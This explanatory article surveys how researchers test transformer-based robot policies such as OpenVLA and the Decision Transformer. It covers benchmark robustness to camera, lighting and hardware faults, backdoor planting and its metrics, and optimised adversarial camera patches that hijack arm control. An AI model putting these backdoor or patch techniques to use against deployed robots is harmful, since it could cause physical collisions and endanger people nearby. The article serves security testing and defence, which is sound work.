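# Testing the security and robustness of robot-control policies learned by large sequence models

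## What is a robot policy built on a sequence model, and how can it fail?

A robot policy is a rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand or derived them from the physics of the machine, but today neural networks often learn them from recorded examples. Since 2021, many of these networks have been transformers, the architecture behind large language models, which predicts the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. In a sequence-model policy, the sequence is a record of observations and actions, and the robot carries out the action that the network predicts.

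Such policies fall into two families. Decision Transformers mostly work on numerical readings such as joint angles and speeds, and they also take a desired score as input. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction, and most of them start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. A tester usually gets either kind as a checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights, and can rarely repeat the training, so the tests have to work without changing the weights.

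### The Decision Transformer

Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of learning to act from a fixed log of past attempts, with no new trials. Each attempt in the log is a trajectory: at every time step a state, an action and a reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, replaced each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the attempt, and wrote the trajectory as one sequence:

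R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

Here R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. The network turns each element into a vector, called a token, and processes the 3K tokens from the last K time steps at once. A causal mask prevents each position from using later ones. At each state's position, the network predicts the action recorded in the log.

Training reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded actions, which the security literature calls the reconstruction loss. This loss is the mean squared error for continuous actions and the cross-entropy for discrete ones. For example, if the recorded motor command is (0.5, −0.2) and the network outputs (0.4, 0.0), the loss for that step is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. The reward is not part of this calculation and enters only through the network's input, where the return-to-go distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

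During training, that label is computed afterwards from the actual rewards. At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the operator sets a target for the total reward they want. Suppose the target is 100. The network receives (100, s₁) and outputs a₁. The robot carries out a₁, and the environment returns a reward of 3 and a new state, s₂. The program lowers the target to 100 − 3 = 97, and the network then receives (100, s₁, a₁, 97, s₂) and outputs a₂. In general, R at step t+1 equals R at step t minus the reward just received.

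This number affects the policy's behaviour. On every task they tried, Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the return they asked for and the return they got. A corrupted reward reading can therefore corrupt the policy's behaviour. If the reading had been 30 instead of 3, the next target would have been 70, and the network would have continued the sequence as if it came from a weaker attempt. Old observations also affect performance. When Chen and colleagues cut the context to a single time step, the score on the Atari game Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

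*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced a close relative, the Trajectory Transformer, in the same month. This model predicts states and rewards as well as actions, and represents each dimension of every state and action as a discrete token. It chooses actions using beam search, a procedure from language processing that extends several candidate sequences in parallel and keeps the best few, here those with the highest predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, then the search starts again.

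*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies both models as "trajectory optimization" (TO), and security researchers use "TO models" to mean the Decision Transformer and its descendants. The term is unrelated to the classical numerical method of the same name. Most of the experiments use simulated walkers and runners, though *Tiny Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion using Decision Transformers* (2024) applies the design to the gait of a four-legged robot.

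### Vision-language-action models

*OpenVLA* (2024), an openly released model that many later studies attack or repair, illustrates how one control step works. The model takes one camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl". Two vision encoders turn patches of the image into feature vectors, and a small network called the projector maps these into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the image and instruction as one sequence and outputs seven tokens, one after another. According to *SCALE* (2026), three tokens encode translation (x, y, z), three encode rotation (roll, pitch, yaw) and one encodes the gripper action. The software converts the tokens back into numbers, the arm moves, and the camera delivers the next image. The model does not use earlier images or actions, which *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*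 (2025) describes as a history length of one.

Llama's vocabulary has no tokens for robot movements, so OpenVLA replaces its 256 least-used tokens with action tokens. Each token stands for one of 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, which keeps a few extreme recordings from widening the bins. On a range from −1 to +1, a bin is about 0.008 wide. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the action tokens. That loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct bin, so it penalises probability placed on a neighbouring bin as much as probability placed on a distant one.

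Some policies still represent actions as discrete tokens. The FAST tokeniser, which *SCALE* describes, compresses a sequence of actions into fewer tokens, much as an image format compresses pixels. *M2Tok* (2026) proposes another such scheme. A policy can also produce actions without using tokens for them.

In direct regression, a small output network maps the language model's final internal state to real-valued movements. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, added such a network to OpenVLA and trained the model to minimise the mean absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions.

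Diffusion and flow matching both generate actions by refining random numbers. A diffusion policy predicts the noise in a noisy action and gradually removes it. Flow matching trains a network on mixtures of noise and recorded actions to predict the direction from the noise to the action. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) attached a smaller flow-matching network, the "action expert", to a vision-language model. At run time, it starts with random values for 50 future actions and shifts them ten times, each time by a tenth of the predicted direction.

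The usual argument for starting from noise is that demonstrators solve the same task in different ways. If half of them pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy trained by regression to predict a single value may steer between the two paths and hit the cup. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that regression and diffusion had comparable task success on the same base model. Regression was faster because their diffusion version needed 50 passes for each prediction. A method can also combine these categories. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) keeps the 256 bins but fills in all the tokens in parallel and revises the uncertain ones.

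The type of output a policy produces affects how it can be tested. A token policy gives a probability for every bin, so a tester can see how close the second most likely bin was to the most likely one. A regression policy gives only a single vector. A flow or diffusion policy can produce different movements from the same image because its starting noise varies, so a tester has to hold the noise fixed to attribute a change in action to a change in input.

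Many VLA models predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the robot executes before the next prediction. Generating a chunk token by token is slow because eight steps of seven tokens require 56 passes through the language model. Kim and colleagues changed the network so that one pass produces all 56 values. Their full method, with chunks of eight steps and regression, raised average success on LIBERO, a simulated set of table-top tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1% and made action generation 26 times faster.

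### Imitation in place of reward

Older security work on learned controllers mostly concerns value-based reinforcement learning, which runs on a different principle. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The estimates have to satisfy the Bellman equation, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats as the common core of dynamic programming and reinforcement learning. In its simplest form:

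Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value Q of an action is the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state s′, where γ is a discount factor. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. A false reward therefore changes the estimates, the change spreads back to earlier states, and the agent acts on the altered estimates.

Most VLA models instead learn by behaviour cloning, in which training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action given the observations and the instruction (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). The Decision Transformer is trained the same way, with the return-to-go as an extra condition. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in these models, therefore classes it as conditioned behaviour cloning.

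An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports that reading. They trained a plain imitator on only the tenth of each log with the highest returns and compared it with the Decision Transformer on simulated control tasks. The imitator averaged 56.7 points and the Decision Transformer 56.1, while an imitator trained on the whole log averaged 39.5. On Atari games, with much less data, the Decision Transformer did clearly better than the selective imitator on three of four games, so it does more than filter the log for good attempts. It still has trouble with stitching, which means joining the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty the central limitation of the approach.

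The contrast has exceptions. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) counts the Decision Transformer as offline reinforcement learning, whose stated aim is to maximise reward. The Trajectory Transformer searches for reward at run time, and some researchers fine-tune VLA models with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The typical checkpoint, though, depends on which actions the training data paired with which inputs, so a security test that looks only for tampered rewards would miss tampering with those pairs.

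### Why small errors grow

A robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes the scene it observes next. One error can therefore lead to others, unlike in an image classifier, where mislabelling one photograph does not affect the next. If a gripper stops five millimetres to the left of where the demonstrators stopped, the next image shows a position that is rare in the training data, the prediction for it is slightly worse, and the arm drifts further. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle for deliberate attacks, where a disturbed image leads to a wrong action, which leads to a new disturbed image.

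The demonstrations are part of the cause. Black and colleagues point out that high-quality recordings contain few mistakes, so a policy trained on them learns little about recovering from mistakes. The team trained first on large, mixed data and then on curated examples to get both recovery and skill.

Comparing a policy's predictions with recorded actions cannot reveal drift from closed-loop error, because every recorded image comes from a position that the demonstrator reached. Detecting drift requires a rollout, which is a complete attempt at the task. A task of 300 steps requires 300 decisions if the policy chooses one action at a time, but 38 if it executes actions in chunks of eight. Kim and colleagues found in simulation that executing whole chunks improved both speed and success. However, if the scene changes mid-chunk, the remaining movements are based on an outdated image. A false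 reading also stays in a Decision Transformer's input for K steps, whereas a false image leaves OpenVLA's input at the next step and only its effect on the scene persists.

### Fragility, adversarial inputs and backdoors

Ordinary fragility means a policy fails under changes nobody intended, such as a lamp in a new place or a camera that has slipped by a few degrees. In an adversarial attack, someone leaves the weights unaltered but searches for an input, such as a printed patch or an oddly worded instruction, that makes the policy produce a wrong action. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the training data or the weights to build a policy that behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears.

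Fragility, adversarial inputs and backdoors can all lead to the same collision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to detect an obstacle. They call this a safety failure if a natural perception error caused it, and a security-induced failure if a patch did. Each cause calls for a different test. To measure fragility, a tester samples changes that occur in practice and counts the failures. Adversarial inputs may be so rare among natural scenes that sampling misses them, so the tester has to search for them as an attacker would. Backdoors are the hardest case because the tester does not know the trigger, and because good performance on ordinary tasks is no evidence of a clean policy, since the attacker optimised the backdoor to preserve that performance.

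### Entry points and levels of access

Liu and colleagues sort attacks into twelve groups by the first boundary the attacker crosses. The following entry points matter most for a single arm controlled by one policy.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Demonstrations or logged trajectories | After training, when the trigger is present |
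| Weights | A finished checkpoint, before the user downloads it | When the trigger is present |
| Fine-tuning | The smaller data set or add-on weights that adapt a model to a new robot | When the trigger is present |
| Sensors | Pixels, objects in view, joint readings; for a Decision Transformer also the reward signal | At once |
| Instruction | The wording of the command | At once |

An attacker can plant a backdoor in one place and trigger it through another, for example by planting it in the model's weights and triggering it through the camera. Liu and colleagues classify such a case as a supply-chain attack, which is useful for testers because inspecting the camera would not reveal the cause. Of the 58 attack studies they collected up to mid-August 2026, 29 involve perception, 29 involve the interface that turns model output into movement, and only four address the robot's internal record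 of its own state and surroundings, with some studies counted more than once. They note that these counts measure researchers' attention, not the danger.

What a tester can find depends on their access to the policy. With black-box access, a tester can only supply images and instructions, watch the actions and count successes. Gradients measure how strongly each input value affects the output, which makes the search for adversarial inputs far more efficient. With access to activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs, a tester can look for traces of a trigger before the arm moves. With the weights, a tester can compare the policy with a trusted copy or edit it. White-box access means having both the weights and the code, from which a tester can compute everything else. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box level for someone who knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

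OpenVLA's weights are publicly available, which helps explain why so much of the research uses it. A customer who uses a commercial policy through a network interface can only query it, while a supplier who planted a backdoor had full access to the model's weights.

### Two measures of a backdoor

Studies of backdoors report how reliably the attack works and how well it hides. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked attempts that produce the attacker's stated result. Dai and colleagues define that result narrowly. They run 100 episodes, insert the trigger at one step of each, and count a success if every component of the action at that step is within a set tolerance of the action the attacker wanted. If the attack succeeds in 90 episodes, the ASR is 0.90.

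Benign task performance (BTP) is the backdoored policy's return without the trigger divided by the clean policy's return, averaged over episodes. If the clean policy earns 3,000 points in every episode and the backdoored one earns 2,850, the BTP is 0.95. If the value is near 1, the user would have no reason to be suspicious during ordinary use.

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different studies are seldom comparable because the studies define success differently. Dai and colleagues count a success when one action matches the attacker's target, which doesn't show whether the robot then fell over or carried on. In other backdoor studies, the attack aims to lower the total return through any action. In work on language attacks, some researchers count a success when the model fails to refuse a harmful command. Liu and colleagues object that this overstates the physical risk, because the robot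 may lack the skill or reach to carry out the command.

If a study counts every failed task as a successful attack, its attack success rate (ASR) can include failures that would have happened without the attack. The OpenVLA policies with 76.5% success on LIBERO failed 23.5% of their attempts with no attacker present, so an ASR of 30% would suggest that the attack had little effect on them. The same ASR would suggest a large effect on the version with 97.1% success, which failed only 2.9% of its attempts without an attacker.

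BTP is limited because it requires the clean policy. A researcher who planted the backdoor has that policy, but a user who downloaded a single checkpoint usually does not, and can only compare the checkpoint's performance with the supplier's claims.

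## How do these policies cope with ordinary changes in the scene and the robot?

To test how a trained policy handles ordinary changes, researchers freeze its weights and run it on familiar tasks with one thing altered, such as the lighting or the camera mount. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, which has 40 standard tasks in four suites of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks have several steps, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it. Many released policies now complete 96% to 98% of the unmodified, or "clean", tasks, so researchers compare them on altered versions instead.

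### LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. The variants cover seven factors: the outside camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting joint angles, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, image noise and the layout of the objects. These factors divide into 21 components. Layout changes, for example, either add unfamiliar objects or move the object the robot has to pick up. Fei and colleagues also sorted the variants into five difficulty levels by how often four reference models succeeded on them.

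Under the usual protocol, a policy trains only on clean LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each variant once. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows this protocol and weights each factor in the total score by its number of variants. The table gives some of Fei and colleagues' results, in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA, built with action chunks and regression.

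| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tasks) | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Arm start | 3.5 | 31.9 | 38.7 | 6.0 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 70.5 | 58.8 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 76.8 | 85.0 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 | 79.0 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
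| All variants together | 15.6 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

Newer checkpoints do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the ABot-M0 policy scored 80.03% over all variants without having been trained on them, compared with 96.75% on clean LIBERO.

The training data matter when comparing such scores. Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from their own generator, which raised its success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. More varied data can therefore repair much of the weakness. But the fine-tuned policy had already trained on this kind of change, whereas a policy trained only on clean data first encounters it in the test.

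### Clean rank and robust rank

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six public checkpoints on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, with three complete runs each. The checkpoints' clean success rates ranged from 96.52% to 98.10%, a spread of 1.58 percentage points. Their average success rates over the six LIBERO-Plus factors other than wording ranged from 70.69% to 85.31%, a spread of 14.62 points.

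The policies' ranking also changed under perturbation. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest clean score but fell to fifth, with 73.91%, while π0.5, the successor to π0, rose from last to first. The rank correlation between the clean and perturbed scores was −0.37, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

A correlation over six models is weak evidence, and some of the differences on clean tasks were smaller than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also accept only three of the six set-ups as faithful to the official protocol, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is not one of them. But even among those three, π0.5 and FastWAM (a policy that builds on a video-prediction model) differed by 0.03 points on clean tasks and by 14.62 points under perturbation.

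Clean scores are a better guide to robustness when they differ widely. Fei and colleagues' ten models had clean scores between 76.5% and 97.6%, and their clean and LIBERO-Plus ranks correlate at about 0.82, although four of the ten are versions of OpenVLA. A policy with 77% clean success is therefore probably less robust than one with 97%, but a difference between 96.5% and 98% is almost no guide to robustness.

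### Why changes in geometry do more harm

The six checkpoints in IndustrialVLA-Bench averaged 58.26% success after camera changes and 60.35% after robot changes, but 95.42% after lighting changes. For the robot factor, LIBERO-Plus varies only the arm's starting joint angles, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a change of appearance or embodiment.

They explain that a lighting change alters the colours in the image but leaves each object in the same place, and the vision encoder removes most of the effect. A camera change alters how positions in the image correspond to positions on the table. Suppose a policy has learned that a bowl in the middle of the image is straight ahead of the arm. If someone turns the camera a few degrees to the right, the bowl appears left of the middle, and the policy reaches too far to the left. A new starting posture causes a related problem, because the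 movement in the demonstrations no longer leads from the gripper to the object.

Lighting changes have only a mild effect on some policies, but not on all. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, succeeded on 8.1% of the lighting variants. To find out why other policies were less affected, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame. Three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts, but they almost never succeeded when both views were black. The wrist camera's close-up view changes little with the room lighting, so it gives the policy a second source of position information.

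The comparison between factors also depends on how large the designers made each change. There is no common scale for comparing ten degrees of camera rotation with a dimmer lamp, and a narrower range of camera angles would have produced a smaller gap. *RoboSeed* similarly cautions that scores on the LIBERO-Plus categories do not establish causes, because the categories differ in difficulty and composition.

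### Testing the explanation on hardware faults

If the geometric explanation is right, a fault should do harm whenever it changes how the image, the arm and the table relate to each other, even if the image looks normal. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this by leaving every LIBERO task unchanged and altering only the robot's hardware and set-up along eleven axes, each at five severity levels. It tests nine policies under the resulting 210 conditions, for a total of 881,500 episodes.

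The average success rate of the eight policies that ran all four suites fell from 93.2% without faults to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest. The mildest level, with changes such as twisting the camera by 2 degrees or shifting the robot's base by 1 centimetre, lowered it by less than two percentage points. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five levels. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on LIBERO-Plus perturbations, and X-VLA is a policy that outputs absolute target positions for the hand instead of displacements.

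| Fault | Directly changes the image? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Outside camera in a new position | Yes | 59.0 | 78.7 | 29.5 |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | Yes | 73.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| Robot base moved and turned | Yes | 58.9 | 60.8 | 85.9 |
| Commands executed in a rotated frame | No | 67.3 | 66.3 | 96.8 |
| Wrong control rate | No | 66.1 | 65.3 | 55.7 |
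| Noise in the reported hand position | No | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.7 |

The rotated frame simulates a calibration error between camera and arm. The first image is identical to the normal one, but when the policy commands a movement straight ahead, the arm moves at an angle. OpenVLA-OFT lost 29 points with this error. The geometric explanation therefore has to include how commands relate to the movements they cause, as well as how the image relates to the table.

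Noise in the reported hand position had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which suggests that the policy locates the arm from camera images. Cui and colleagues checked this by feeding the same noise into the motor controller's estimate of the arm's position, which made the arm move wrongly. With 2 centimetres of noise in that estimate, success on the Spatial suite fell to 47%.

X-VLA was hardly affected by the rotated frame, possibly because its commands specify a fixed target, so each new command can correct the remaining error, whereas errors in a series of displacements can add up. X-VLA also differs from the other policies in training data and chunk length, so the comparison does not establish that this is the cause. X-VLA did poorly when the camera was moved, so a policy that tolerates one geometric fault may not tolerate another.

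The OFT-Plus results show the same pattern. Training on varied outside-camera views raised the success rate by almost 20 points when the outside camera was moved, but made no difference when the wrist camera was shifted. The policy evidently learned to tolerate the kind of camera change it had trained on, but not new viewpoints in general.

Control rate is the exception, because it concerns timing. At the usual 20 commands per second, the arm completes about 17% of a requested displacement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to request large movements. At 5 commands per second, it completes about 64% and overshoots. These percentages come from replaying a single action chunk, but average success fell sharply, to 15.3% at 5 commands per second. A broader explanation fits all of these results better, namely that the policy has learned a fixed relation between what it sees, what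 it commands and how the arm responds, and changing any part of that relation can reduce performance.

A low score counts against a policy only if the task is still possible. To check this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations, with corrections for some of the faults, and tested whether the relevant objects were still visible to the cameras. In about 5% of the episodes with altered cameras, a needed object never came into view. Objects out of view cannot explain the largest drops in score, because OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% on the Goal suite at the fourth level of camera movement even though the objects were visible in all of those episodes.

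### Blur, delay and faulty sensors

LIBERO-RIG tests the mounting and calibration of the equipment but leaves out many faults in the signals. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more of these, with 22 perturbations of vision, language, the arm's reported state, action execution and the environment. It tested seven policies at three severities, with 93,800 rollouts in all. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbations and from 39.68% to 62.68% with them.

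Occlusion, which masks part of the image, was the most harmful perturbation, leaving the policies with an average of only 32.7% of their clean success. It doesn't fit neatly into the contrast between geometry and appearance, because a mask changes no positions but can hide them. Blur affected the policies very differently. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2.3% of its clean success, while another policy kept 68.6%. Delaying commands did more damage than dropping them, with 47.7% of clean success kept under delays and 70.2% under drops.

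Noise in the reported hand position was the second most harmful perturbation, with 39.1% retained. This contradicts the LIBERO-RIG result, even though both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 with position noise of up to 5 centimetres. LIBERO-MOR used larger rotation errors and different software to connect the policies to the simulator. Where the noise enters could also matter, as Cui and colleagues' controller experiment showed, but the disagreement can't be settled from the published results.

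Some of the other losses in LIBERO-MOR are also hard to attribute to the perturbation. π0.5 kept 76.8% of its clean success under brightness changes, whereas it succeeded on 96.76% of the lighting variants in IndustrialVLA-Bench. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its clean success at all three levels of motion blur, so stronger blur did not increase the loss. Chen and colleagues stop every attempt after 220 steps, even on the Long tasks, for which other testers allow 520, so a policy that recovers slowly from a disturbance would run out of time. The differences between perturbations are probably more reliable than the overall size of the drop.

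### Policies that ignore the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 79.5% of the LIBERO-Plus variants with reworded instructions. It may handle many phrasings, or it may hardly use the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction entirely. Success on the Object suite stayed nearly the same, and only the Long suite dropped a lot.

They then changed the instruction in a scene where the policy had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, telling it to pick up the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recordings the arm tended to carry out the original movement. A policy can learn to ignore the instruction if the scene alone predicts the correct action in the training data, because using the instruction then doesn't reduce the training loss.

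Changes in object position led to a similar result. Several policies still worked well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object moved, which Fei and colleagues interpret as reliance on memorised positions. Success collapsed when all the camera images were black, which suggests that the policies do not simply replay a recording. This evidence is limited, however, because the policies were never trained on black images.

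Later results show that not all policies ignore language. Wang and colleagues tested their six checkpoints on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of reworded instructions with the same meaning. Success rates ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%, between 15.67 and 45.39 points below the clean scores. These policies clearly respond to the text, but they depend on familiar phrasing. The choice of paraphrases also affects the results, since the same six policies averaged 84.34% on the language variants of LIBERO-Plus and 70.87% on LIBERO-Para.

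Even OpenVLA-OFT does not completely ignore text. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction in LIBERO-MOR and kept the original wording, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to almost zero, while five of the seven policies kept about 60% to 73% of their original success rate. A policy can therefore make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when its form is unfamiliar. A tester needs to check at least that a paraphrase leaves the behaviour unchanged and that a new goal in the same scene changes it.

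### Several changes at once

A robot in a new building may face a different camera angle, different light and a slightly worn arm all at once. Success rates measured for each change separately are not enough to determine how often it will succeed. Suppose a policy is tested under two changes, one at a time, from the same set of starting positions, and succeeds from 75% of them in each test. If both changes cause failures from the same positions, the policy succeeds in both tests from 75% of positions. If the failures never overlap, it does so from only 50%. Multiplying the rates gives 56%, assuming the failures are independent. None of these figures includes any new difficulty that arises when the changes occur together.

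Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and found that success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the changes acted independently. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, made a more detailed comparison using 400 fixed configurations, each with a task, a starting state and a specific setting for each of six changes: camera, lighting, arm position, image quality, execution of commands and wording. They ran six policies on every configuration under each change alone and under all six together, at three severities.

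This pairing shows two opposite outcomes. In an emergent failure, the policy succeeds under each change alone but fails under the combination. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under the combination. At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.50% of configurations and compensated successes in 13.75%. The average therefore moved by only 0.25 points, even though the outcome changed in more than a quarter of the configurations.

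Combined changes sometimes did clearly more harm than the single changes predicted. For the policy VLA-JEPA at the middle severity, outcomes changed in 34.5% of configurations, and success with all changes together was 11 percentage points below the share of configurations that survived each change separately. At the mildest severity, three quarters of the same policy's failures under the combined changes were emergent, so tests of one change at a time would have missed them. The net difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in ten of the 18 pairings of policy and severity, and it was not always negative.

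Chance may account for some of the changed outcomes, because three of the policies have randomness in their inference. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the runs for those three, the rates of emergent failure and compensated success moved by less than three percentage points. But chance could produce equally stable rates, so the repetition does not show that the same configurations changed each time. The OpenVLA-OFT results are stronger evidence against chance because that policy is not one of the three.

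### What these benchmarks leave out

All of these benchmarks test a fixed list of changes, so a policy can do well on every item and still fail under a change that isn't on the list. The designers also chose the sizes of the changes, and Cui and colleagues state that even their mildest levels do not represent measured drift on real robots. A tester who knows how far the cameras in a particular factory tend to move can learn more from the results near that value than from the average over all levels.

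The policies are also tested on the tasks they were fine-tuned for. A LIBERO-Plus variant moves the camera or the bowl, but in most cases the robot still has to perform one of the 40 movements in the demonstrations. High robustness on such variants is weak evidence of robustness on new tasks, with other robot arms or in rooms unlike the simulated ones. The benchmarks described here include no Decision Transformers, so their results apply only to policies that work from images.

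Almost all of the evidence comes from simulation, and how well simulated success predicts success on a real robot is a separate statistical problem. Feng and colleagues tested a physical arm, with 25 trials per task and condition, but they varied only distracting objects and the background, not the camera positions that cause the largest losses in simulation. The usual measure also records only whether the robot succeeded or failed. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such scores as safety certificates, because they leave out how hard the arm hits something and how close people are.

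Finally, the designers chose these changes without searching for those that would harm a given policy most, so a policy that scores well may still fail on adversarial inputs.

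## How easily can chosen inputs make a trained policy fail?

The search for an adversarial input is an optimisation problem, much like training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error, whereas an attack leaves them frozen and adjusts the input to increase one. For camera images, the search takes this form:

choose δ to maximise the average of L(π(o + δ, ℓ), a), with no pixel changed by more than ε

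Here o is the image, ℓ the instruction, π the policy and a the correct action. L measures how wrong the policy's action is, δ is the change to the image, and ε limits the size of δ. With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to find which pixel changes increase L fastest. Without that access, the attacker can try changes and keep those that increase L, or compute δ on a different model, called the surrogate, and test whether it also works on π.

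The limit determines what kind of attacker the test represents. A pixel budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. A patch can have any colours but has to stay inside a small area. The patches in *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. In a text attack, the attacker can add or replace a limited number of words.

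A per-frame attack computes a new δ for every image while the robot is moving, so the attacker needs control of the live camera feed and enough time to compute each δ. A universal perturbation is a single δ, computed in advance from many recorded images and added to every frame. A printed patch must be universal because it cannot change while the robot works. Under the same limit on δ, the best per-frame attack does at least as much harm as the best universal one, since a per-frame attacker could add the universal δ to every frame.

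Most of these searches maximise the error in single actions on recorded images. The policy may correct one bad action at the next step, so testers measure the failure rate in rollouts.

### Patches in the camera's view

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA with a small, colourful patch. The standard attack on an image classifier makes the correct answer less likely. Against OpenVLA, this may only shift the prediction to a neighbouring action bin, which changes the movement by less than 0.01. The team therefore designed three attack objectives based on the robot's movement.

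UADA pushes a movement towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. If the range is −1 to +1 and the correct value is 0.2, the target is −1. UPA steers the hand away from the correct direction of travel. TMA trains the patch to make the policy output a value the attacker picked. The attacks raised failure rates by up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot.

Wang, Han and colleagues also report the error in each action as a share of the largest possible error. If the correct value is 0.2 and the policy outputs −0.4, the error is 0.6 out of a possible 1.2, or 50%. This measure can show the effect of a patch even in attempts that succeed.

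### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Fu and colleagues tested these patches, and one of their own, on twelve policies in LIBERO, with 500 attempts per policy. They computed every patch on a single surrogate, the OpenVLA checkpoint for the Spatial suite. The table gives failure rates in per cent, and its last three columns are averages over the policies in each group.

| Patch | Surrogate | Three other OpenVLA checkpoints | Four UniVLA checkpoints | Four CronusVLA checkpoints |
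|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 28.7 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 26.8 | 33.5 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Picture of a robot arm | 66.2 | 44.7 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| UADA (three movement axes) | 100.0 | 96.2 | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| VLA-Hijack | 100.0 | 99.9 | 73.6 | 21.1 |

On the surrogate, a patch of random noise added 11 percentage points to the failure rate, while UADA added 84, so most of the damage there came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the image. On CronusVLA, however, UADA raised the failure rate only about three points more than noise did.

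UADA depends on OpenVLA's action tokens, as *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also points out, but the other two designs represent actions differently. VLA-Hijack targets the image features instead. Fu and colleagues argue that a policy must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so their patch suppresses the real arm's features and produces similar features at the patch's location.

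Some evidence supports this explanation. Patches optimised only for action error also came to resemble robot arms. VLA-Hijack lost most of its effect on UniVLA without the part that suppresses the real arm. The explanation also fits Cui and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA-OFT seems to locate its arm from the cameras. The results for the plain picture of an arm are weaker support, because it did much more harm than noise on OpenVLA but hardly any more on CronusVLA.

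Fu and colleagues report an average transfer failure rate of 61.64%. That figure includes the three other OpenVLA checkpoints, which share the surrogate's architecture. Over the eight UniVLA and CronusVLA policies, the average is 47.3%, compared with 8.2% for random noise. Rates for individual policies range from 12.4% on one CronusVLA checkpoint to 100% on one UniVLA checkpoint.

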